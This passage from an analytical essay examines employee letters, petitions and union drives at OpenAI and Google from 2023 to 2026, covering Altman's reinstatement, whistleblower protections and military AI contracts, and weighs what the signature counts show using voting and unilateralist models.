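The board also faced pressure from investors. Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were exploring legal action, and Microsoft's chief executive said he would back Altman wherever he worked. Since all this happened within the same few days, it is impossible to say whether the letter would have succeeded without the investors, though it is hard to see how the investors alone could have caused a mass departure of staff.

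### Whether 747 signatures were 747 judgments

No single employee could have restored Altman, so the letter avoided the unilateralist's curse. It is harder to judge how strongly the size of the majority suggests that the signers were right.

The count of 747 to 23 isn't enough to show whether the majority was right. If each employee judged independently and was right only 51 percent of the time, the formula for majorities in the previous section would put the odds that a majority with a margin of 724 votes was right at nearly four trillion to one. But 770 people like that would have split almost evenly, so either the answer was obvious or something pushed nearly everyone the same way. In the earlier model, a good step worth about +1.9 wins 97 percent approval from people with no bias, and a harmful step worth −1 wins the same approval if some shared influence adds about 2.9 to everybody's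 estimate. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about why people signed.

Money was one influence on many of the signers. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages and might have closed the next month. Three former employees who had planned to take part told the reporters that they now expected no sale, or a lower price. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. One employee quoted by DailyAI thought that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

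That is one person's account, and no one has published a survey of the signers' motives or a breakdown of what each stood to gain. People can also have a financial reason to believe something true. But employees had a financial incentive to sign whether or not the board had been right about Altman, which matters when interpreting the number of signatures.

Employees also faced social pressure to sign. According to Wccftech, some told Business Insider that they had felt it. Colleagues sent imploring messages to people who hesitated. Toner later claimed that many staff had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Her account should be treated with some caution because she had just lost a fight with him, but the fear would have been reasonable, because if Altman won, he would return to a company where a public list showed who had not backed him.

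Signers could also see who else had signed. By the time reporters published the count of 505, Murati and Sutskever had signed the letter. Employees posted updated totals, and The Guardian described them tweeting the same slogan together, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Of the 265 people who had not signed at that point, 242 signed by the end of the day. Some had probably just woken up or opened their email. Others may have followed the crowd, as in the cascades described earlier, but the totals don't show how many.

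The published names contain one hint that views varied more than the headline figure suggests. Nine people who had co-written an OpenAI interpretability paper still worked there, and only five of them had signed when about 700 of the 770 employees had. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, often with safety in mind. Nine people are far too few to establish a pattern, and some of the other four may have signed that evening.

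### What the signers knew

The signers knew very little about why the board had dismissed Sam Altman. The board had given them a phrase about candour, and OpenAI had declined to answer questions about what it meant. The Decoder reported that the signers complained that the directors had still not clearly explained the dismissal.

Much more about the dismissal came out later. Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024) covers a May 2024 interview in which Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman had misinformed the directors about the company's few formal safety processes. In 2026 several of those involved testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another co-founder. Toner told the court that there had been "no one single cause", and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance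 to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had brought them too late, so its verdict did not settle who was right about the dismissal.

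Most of the 747 employees probably had not read Sutskever's memo before they signed, so they could not weigh its evidence. Some might still have wanted Altman back if they had read it.

The most revealing signers are Sutskever and Murati, who certainly knew more than the others. Sutskever had written the memo, but he testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her. She still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

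According to this testimony, both of them signed to prevent the company's collapse, not because they thought the accusations against Altman were false. The main reason to expect a collapse was that everyone else was threatening to leave. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, a person who thought the board had been right about Altman could still reasonably conclude that the company would not survive without him. Each signature gave the next person a stronger reason to sign, even if she learned nothing new about Altman from it. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover votes like this, in which each voter's best choice depends on how the others have voted.

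### The case for the signers

The staff did have direct evidence of how the board had behaved since Friday. They had watched it dismiss a chief executive without a usable explanation and go through two interim replacements in one weekend. Murati, who had her own doubts about Altman, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Shear, whom the board had just appointed, wrote that it had handled the dismissal "very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days. An employee didn't need to know whether Altman had lied to conclude that these directors should not be running the company. The signers were well informed on that question, and they may have been nearly unanimous because the answer was plain.

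The directors' alleged remark about destroying the company is weaker evidence against them than the signers supposed. OpenAI's stated mission was to benefit humanity, and a nonprofit director could honestly believe that closing the company might serve that mission better than keeping it open. Still, directors who believe this have to persuade the company's employees. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but failed to convince executives or employees that he should go.

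Distrust of the board justified demanding an explanation, an outside investigation or new directors, but not, by itself, reinstating Altman before anyone had examined the accusations. Investigators examined them after he was reinstated, and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators reached that conclusion.

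The 747 signatures show that OpenAI's staff agreed on a course of action and had the bargaining power to impose it. They are much weaker evidence that Altman deserved to return, because most signers knew little about the accusations and shared several reasons for signing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the company, later said he agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign because of problems with the letter's details. A private poll could have had separate questions on whether the directors should go, whether Altman should come back and whether the respondent would really leave. The letter combined all three under one signature, so the final count did not distinguish Aschenbrenner from someone who didn't sign because they thought the board had been right.

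## The June 2024 "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop punishing employees who warn others about risks. Six months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign over Sam Altman's dismissal. The letter's signatories did not threaten to disrupt the companies' work, and they were probably too few to do so.

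### The exit agreements

The dispute began with the paperwork OpenAI gave to people who resigned. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company, and employees generally assumed this equity was theirs once it had vested, meaning they had worked long enough to earn it. But in its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The release offered them nothing else in return for signing.

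A departing employee who signed the agreement promised not to make disparaging statements in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except her lawyer, financial advisers and immediate family. If she broke either promise, OpenAI could reclaim the equity and recover its legal costs. Willison quotes Kelsey Piper, who exposed the agreement for the news site Vox, as writing that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a violation.

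The secrecy made it hard for departing employees to resist together. Those who had signed could not warn the people who left after them, so each person had to decide without knowing what the others had done. The release exempted protected concerted activity, the US labour law term for employees acting together over their working conditions, but a researcher worried about AI risk might not have known whether her criticism qualified.

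A second Vox investigation found two cases in which OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign the documents. When one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He valued the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, recounts that he mentioned the refusal in a LessWrong comment on 11 May and put the loss at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Vox published its first report on the exit agreements six days after that comment.

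Kokotajlo did not wait for colleagues to agree, and the unilateralist's curse gives little reason to think he should have. He mainly risked his own money, and he revealed the terms of a contract, not a dangerous technical secret. The arrangement could stay hidden only if everyone kept quiet, so one person's refusal did much to end it.

Altman apologised the day after the first Vox report and wrote that he had not known about the threat to cancel equity. Vox then obtained documents he had signed in April 2023 that allowed the company to do this. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees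 from the old ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

Several safety researchers left during the same spring. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, announced their departures in May. OpenAI disbanded the team within days, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of that team, for allegedly leaking information. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security, and the company told him that without the memo he would have received only a warning. If that is true, even writing to OpenAI's own board could put an employee's job at risk.

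### Who signed

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, organised the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge. The signatures break down as follows:

| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
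| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All signers | 7 | 6 | 13 |

All five named signers from OpenAI had already left. Kokotajlo said the current employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation. The only named signer still working at one of the two labs was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every leading lab.

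Press accounts of the signers differ. The New York Times counted nine current and former OpenAI employees, although eleven signed. VentureBeat gave the correct totals but left Carroll Wainwright out of its list of names. In the New York Post article *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, Barrabi (2024) described the signers as current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although their only connection to Anthropic is that Nanda once worked there. TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* has the right numbers, but its headline slightly overstates the letter. The signers wrote that AI companies have a great deal of information about the risks that outsiders don't, and that the public can't rely on all of them to share it voluntarily.

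Thirteen voluntary signatures are poor evidence of what the signers' colleagues thought. The four current OpenAI employees who signed would have been about half of one percent of the company's roughly 770 employees in November 2023. The organisers have not published how many people they asked to sign. Some of the former employees who signed had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has become concerned with preventing AI from causing human extinction, so they may have shared assumptions that many of their colleagues did not. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent.

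The small number of signatures doesn't show that other employees disagreed, since anyone who feared losing a job or valuable shares had a good reason not to sign, even anonymously. Endorsements from the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell made the letter more credible, but they didn't show what OpenAI's staff believed.

The signers' complaint about OpenAI's contracts didn't depend on how many people made it, because anyone could read the exit agreement that Vox had published. One genuine copy was better evidence of the agreement's terms than hundreds of signatures would have been. Claims about whether OpenAI's technology was dangerous were much harder for outsiders to check. The 747 signers in 2023 had needed numbers because they were threatening to leave.

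### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This was aimed at agreements like OpenAI's, and the wording seems broad enough to cover blocking someone from selling shares as well as cancelling the shares.

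The second was an anonymous process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signers wanted the process to be "verifiably anonymous", which suggests that employees shouldn't have to take the company's word that nobody could trace them. This could matter a good deal to someone in the position Aschenbrenner describes.

Third, the signers wanted a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff could raise concerns about the company's technology with the public, the board, regulators or the independent organisation, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. An engineer could tell an interviewer that she thinks the company is moving too fast, but she couldn't publish its code.

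The fourth principle went furthest. It would commit a company not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that nobody should release more confidential information than necessary, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

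This order gives companies a reason to build the process, since a company that doesn't give employees somewhere else to take confidential information has to accept that they may disclose it publicly.

The letter doesn't define an adequate process or a failed one, and it doesn't say who decides. Suppose the researcher takes her alarming test results to the independent organisation, and its experts conclude that she has misread them. She might accept their answer, or decide that the process has failed and go to a reporter. The letter doesn't make clear which of these the signers had in mind.

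### A joint demand to protect people who act alone

The thirteen signers acted together, but they asked for protection for individuals. The four principles don't require a would-be whistleblower to consult a colleague, win a vote or find a second person who agrees. If companies had adopted the principles without creating an adequate process for raising concerns, more people would have been free to disclose secrets on their own judgment, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse.

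Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, made a similar objection at the time. He supported some protection for whistleblowers, but he thought this letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information at will, "based on their own judgement". He warned that such disclosures could be dangerous in themselves. He also thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later reveal what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with that last point. She said colleagues had asked for her opinion before launches, knowing she might cause a delay, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

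Fear of retaliation already deters mistaken disclosures, but it also deters justified ones. The table below uses the model from earlier sections, with twenty people who hold the same files and judge independently. It assumes that fear silences people at random, although in practice it probably silences people who are unsure more than those who are certain.

| Arrangement | Harmful disclosure (V* = −1) happens | Good disclosure (V* = +1) happens |
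|---|---|---|
| Nobody fears retaliation | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Fear silences nine people in ten | 27% | 83% |
| Fear silences 99 people in 100 | 3% | 16% |
| One reviewer decides, and everyone accepts the answer | 16% | 84% |

The reviewer in the last row is no more accurate than a single employee. Even so, review is slightly better than silencing nine people in ten, both at stopping harmful disclosures and at allowing good ones. It also spares the people who are right from losing their jobs or savings. An independent organisation could therefore check solo judgment by replacing twenty separate decisions with one.

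The advantage disappears if every employee would still go public after hearing the reviewer's reasons for refusing. The chance of a harmful disclosure then returns to 97 percent. The reviewer also needs enough information to disagree for good reasons. Outside experts own no OpenAI equity and have different colleagues, so they may avoid errors that the staff share. But if they see only the files the employee brings, they may well repeat her mistake. The signers did not propose giving the organisation the power to demand records from the company.

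According to thezvi, two signers, William Saunders and Ziegler, argued that the aim was to create a procedure people would use. Thezvi accepted that companies might not create one without the threat of disclosure, and he rejected Achiam's claim that the letter left staff free to disclose whatever they wanted. But he thought the fourth principle went too far. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking and rely on people to break it, and accept the consequences, when the danger is great enough.

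This would work somewhat like the higher cut-off that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, because someone who expects to suffer badly for speaking out will want to be surer of her evidence. But how much she would suffer depends on her circumstances as well as on the strength of her case. An employee whose visa depends on her job may stay silent even with excellent evidence, while a rich colleague can risk being wrong.

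### The complaint that the letter had few specifics

The letter contained little about what was going wrong inside OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that the accompanying New York Times article included only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo. He said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Microsoft denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, so it did little to settle the matter.

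Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was harsher. In *The Open Letter*, he complained that the signers wrote about legal agreements when they should have described the dangers. He thought they should speak out whatever the consequences for them.

The letter had already offered one explanation, that confidentiality agreements kept the signers from saying more. This was at least partly true of Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement but still had a duty of confidentiality from when he joined the company. Platformer wrote that such agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. Outsiders can't test this explanation, because someone with no damning evidence could also claim that a contract prevents them from sharing it.

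Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher who signed, gave a better reason for the letter, one that did not depend on any hidden scandal. AI companies make voluntary safety promises, and the public has no good way to tell whether they keep them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing its models for severe risks. He thought it was well drafted, but if managers gave the responsible team too little time to carry it out, the team might have nobody outside the company to tell. Nanda, who raised no complaint about his employers, made much the same case when he signed.

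Hammond was asking the signers to do what the principle of conformity discourages. If each had published whatever alarmed them most, readers would have had more to judge, but nobody would have checked the claims first. The signers instead limited themselves to a demand about policy. This avoided the harm a mistaken disclosure could do, but it gave the public much less reason to believe that OpenAI was dangerous.

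OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. This response did not commit OpenAI to any of the four principles. A company hotline lets employees complain anonymously, but it is not the independent organisation the signers had asked for. Google declined to comment.

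### What changed afterwards

OpenAI made its most important concession on exit agreements twelve days before the letter appeared, when it wrote to former staff on 23 May. This followed Kokotajlo's refusal and the reports in Vox. The hotline had been running since April, and the company had set up the Safety and Security Committee in late May. The letter can't have caused OpenAI's promises, but it may have made it harder for the company to back out of them.

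Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the releases covered a majority of past employees, but not all. OpenAI told some that it was releasing them and others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, realised that his release allowed him to criticise the company but not to disclose that the ban had existed, so he had to ask OpenAI for permission to mention it.

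*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed their release. AIWI counts five who have, although more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Schlatter's experience suggests one reason for the silence. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, and she said all of them later told her they were free. So OpenAI probably released far more people than have confirmed it publicly.

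Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its co-founders wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones. The 1 June date was three days before the letter and two weeks after Vox's first report.

OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024, alleging that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. AIWI found no public record of any action by the SEC. Five senators then wrote to Altman, asking for answers about OpenAI's safety commitments and employment practices by 13 August (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). AIWI credits the affair with influencing whistleblower bills in Congress and the states, including one that California enacted in September 2025. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the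 joint letter and how much to Kokotajlo and Vox.

OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, which was the clearest change in reporting channels after the letter. AIWI dates the publication to October 2024 in one passage and to April in another. OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and tells employees that they may report to government agencies. AIWI worries that the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise with no legal force, and that the people handling complaints may not be independent enough of executives, lawyers and human resources.

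As of January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scored companies out of ten on whether their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements allowed warnings about safety. Anthropic scored ten because it had explicitly stated that such agreements could not prevent such warnings. OpenAI and Google each scored seven. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

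The letter doesn't seem to have ended the named signers' careers. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, so these cases can't show how the company would have treated one who did.

### Former staff and the restructuring

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees acted together again, this time over a plan to remove the company's business from its nonprofit's control. Twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the company was abandoning the nonprofit purpose that had attracted them to it. Lessig filed the request for them.

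Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined more than twenty other people in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They asked the two officials to halt the restructuring, demand more information and make sure the nonprofit stayed in control. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists five people who took part in both efforts, so sixteen former employees joined at least one. Two of the five, Hilton and Kokotajlo, had also signed the 2024 letter. This time all nine former employees gave their names.

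These efforts carried less risk of a harmful mistake than a public disclosure of company secrets would have. The attorneys general and the judge could hear OpenAI's side before acting, so the outcome didn't depend on whichever former employee was most alarmed. The signers of the open letter could make their case largely from OpenAI's founding documents and its leaders' past statements. Even a few signatures could have some influence, because OpenAI needed both attorneys general to approve its plan and had to finish by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment.

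OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen the nonprofit and give the business a legal form similar to Anthropic's. It added that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, implying a competing interest. The organisers of the open letter answered that none of its nine signers from OpenAI worked there. The 2026 verdict against Musk was based on his delay in suing, so it did not settle whether the twelve former employees were right that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

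## The 2026 staff campaigns over military use of AI

The letters of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from people who had already left OpenAI. In 2026, hundreds of current employees at Google and OpenAI campaigned over whether their companies should let the US military use their AI for anything the law allows. Between February and May they moved from an open letter to a court brief, a second letter and a union drive, and some talked about strikes. As they escalated to riskier or less reversible steps, they had to find out each time how many colleagues would join them.

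### Project Maven

Google staff had won a similar fight in 2018, after discovering that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against it, and several resigned (Stan, 2026, *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal*). Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

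The protest changed what Google did, but according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft took over the Pentagon's drone work. Still, the dispute set back the Pentagon's use of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

By 2026 Google's employees had less power to repeat this. One person told Fortune (2026) that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Stan adds that Google could easily afford to lose Maven, which was worth a few million dollars, but by 2026 military AI was a far larger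 market and Google's rivals were signing contracts.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The 2026 campaign began with a dispute at another company, Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract ruled out using its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal strikes without human involvement. Defense officials demanded that Anthropic drop these limits by Friday 27 February. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models, and to declare it a "supply chain risk", which could end its sales to military contractors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. A senior defense official responded on social media that Anthropic was putting American safety at risk. The Pentagon also said, through its under secretary Emil Michael, that it had offered concessions and was open to more talks.

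Google and OpenAI were holding their own talks with the Pentagon about classified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached an agreement that week. In the days before the deadline, Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They verified that signers were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public, and about half did. Lee (2026) says the letter was also open to former staff, though Engadget and *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) give counts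 of current employees only.

| Date of count | Google | OpenAI | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | 223 | Lee |
| About 27 February, later count | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| By 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |

The signers accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They thought this would work only if people at each company didn't know where the others stood, and the letter was meant to tell them.

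This information, if believed, could change the outcome because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose that, compared with signing a contract, Google's leaders would gain b if both companies refused and lose c if Google refused alone. They should refuse only if they think the probability that OpenAI will refuse is greater than c / (b + c). If c is three times b, they need to be more than 75 percent sure that OpenAI will refuse. OpenAI's leaders face the same problem, so both companies could sign even if both would prefer a joint refusal.

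The letter supplied only part of that information. It showed Google's leaders what 93 OpenAI employees wanted, but Sam Altman and his executives would decide what OpenAI did. It also covered only two suppliers. The labs themselves were in a unilateralist situation, because any lab with a good enough model can sell it to the military whatever the others do, and xAI had already agreed. Google and OpenAI could have made the Pentagon's position harder by refusing, but they could not have kept AI out of the uses the signers feared.

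On the day of the deadline, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI claimed its contract protected both red lines, but some outside analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, and Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

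The joint refusal had therefore failed at OpenAI while the letter was still gaining signatures. About 230 more people signed it between 28 February and 10 March, when they could still hope to influence Google.

The signatures are weak evidence of what either workforce thought. Google has about 187,000 employees, according to Lee, so its 573 signers were about 0.3 percent. Most of the rest don't build AI, and many may never have seen the letter. But the signers were more willing to give their names than the signers in June 2024, when all four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous. Perhaps they felt safer in a larger group, or it helped that Altman was publicly taking a similar position.

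A coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published another letter on the day of the deadline. The coalition asked Google, Amazon and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's demands and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, Bloomberg reported. An engineer who opposed autonomous weapons but supported immigration enforcement could sign "We Will Not Be Divided" but not this letter. Broader demands may build alliances between campaigns, but they make it harder to tell what any one signer believes.

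### The court brief

After the talks failed, the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign companies. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders give a court their views on a case. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness. The signatories, who included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed in a personal capacity.

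Signing the brief was a bigger step than signing the letter because it meant opposing the government in court on behalf of a competitor. But a mistaken brief would probably do little harm, as a judge would hear both sides before ruling. The judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". This supports the signers' legal position but doesn't settle whether Anthropic's limits on military use were wise.

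The brief may have worried the Pentagon more than its small number of signers would suggest. The New York Times reported in March that some officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven. One former official said the Google signatures had added to their concern that the company might back out again. Dean's signature probably mattered a good deal, because he helps lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. The former official was describing other people's thinking, however, and any hesitation did not last.

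### The April letter and Google's agreement

In late April more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military AI work. The total soon passed 600, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune in early May that it had reached around a thousand. Stan reports that more than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate internal letter opposing the use of their research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting.

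The February signers objected to two uses of AI, whereas the April signers asked Google to reject a whole category of contracts. Google agreed within days to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions and requires the company to help adjust safety settings at the government's request. The networks are cut off from Google's own systems, so the company can't see what the military asks its models to do.

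Google told its staff that providing its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. It has also said that the benefits of its work must outweigh the risks and that AI should not be used without appropriate human oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, defended working with governments, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and democratic values might not prevail. Google could also point to its withdrawal in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms as evidence that its internal checks had worked. It withdrew after an ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

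The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept all lawful uses of their AI, and several other large technology companies agreed. Michael said the Pentagon would never again depend on a single AI provider. The case for this position is serious because voters can remove a government but not the managers or engineers of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool during an operation. The signers' best answer is that lawmakers wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse everyone's data cheaply, so "lawful uses" may include things they never considered.

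The model of the unilateralist's curse fits this dispute less well than it fit the hidden test results, because in the model people disagree only when they make mistakes. Two employees who agree on everything Gemini will do for the Pentagon may still disagree about whether it should, because they have different views on war or on how far to trust the government. A vote can show how many employees hold each view, but Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to think the majority's values are correct.

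### One researcher's attempts to persuade Google from inside

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about three months trying to prevent the agreement and left the company after it was signed. His account describes in unusual detail what employees tried before the union drive. It is one participant's version, and he withholds most private conversations, so outsiders can't check important parts of it.

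In February Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business about the company's work for immigration agencies, and none of them replied. When the Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic, he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to support its rival. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He approached them privately and, with some friends, collected about 250 signatures within a day or two on a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that crossed the red lines. The Decoder relayed an early press count of more than 100 signatures.

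This was a good way to find supporters quickly but a poor way to measure opinion, because Turner began with people who had already shown that they agreed. Many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but the petition mentioned only Americans, to improve its chances. Turner later regretted that wording. In April he signed the letter to Pichai even though he thought refusing all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line.

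Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract the company could accept. The contract would have required human control over the use of force and banned the use of AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. Under the proposal, seven senior employees would have reviewed defence contracts and advised the chief scientist, and AI staff would have learned each year whether management had overruled the reviewers. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says he never received an evaluation. Senior managers had assured him that Google wouldn't accept an "all lawful use" deal, and he had circulated a memo predicting that it would. He learned from a group chat late at night that Google had accepted one.

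Turner's main plan depended on Dean. He thought Google could ignore the resignations of a hundred engineers, but not those of a handful of people it couldn't replace. He also thought management could break up a group of senior staff by offering some of them large bonuses to stay, since none would know how committed the others were. So he hoped that Dean alone would threaten to leave, and he found several senior colleagues who indicated they would support him.

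This plan would have given one person a near-veto over the contract. It might have worked where petitions failed, but it would also have recreated the spoiler case. Turner had consulted hundreds of colleagues about the goal, but their agreement would not have corrected the mistake if Dean had misjudged a particular contract.

Dean signed the court brief and remained at Google after the agreement. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. That doesn't follow, since Dean could have pressed Pichai hard and lost, or the Pentagon could have rejected any limits.

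When Turner wrote his account, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, a director of Android security. The OpenAI staff of November 2023 had threatened to leave together and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. The Google signers didn't say what they would do if management refused their request, so refusing it had few immediate consequences.

### The DeepMind ballot

DeepMind employees in London turned to unions to press their demands more forcefully. On 5 May news outlets reported that the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite had asked Google to recognise them, which would mean they could negotiate with the company on behalf of DeepMind's UK staff. The CWU said 98 percent had backed the request in a vote.

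The 98 percent figure comes from a vote by Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind on whether to seek recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees in general had not voted. Stan wrongly presents the figure as a vote by DeepMind's UK workers to unionise. Stan also gives the date as April, while the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives it as early May.

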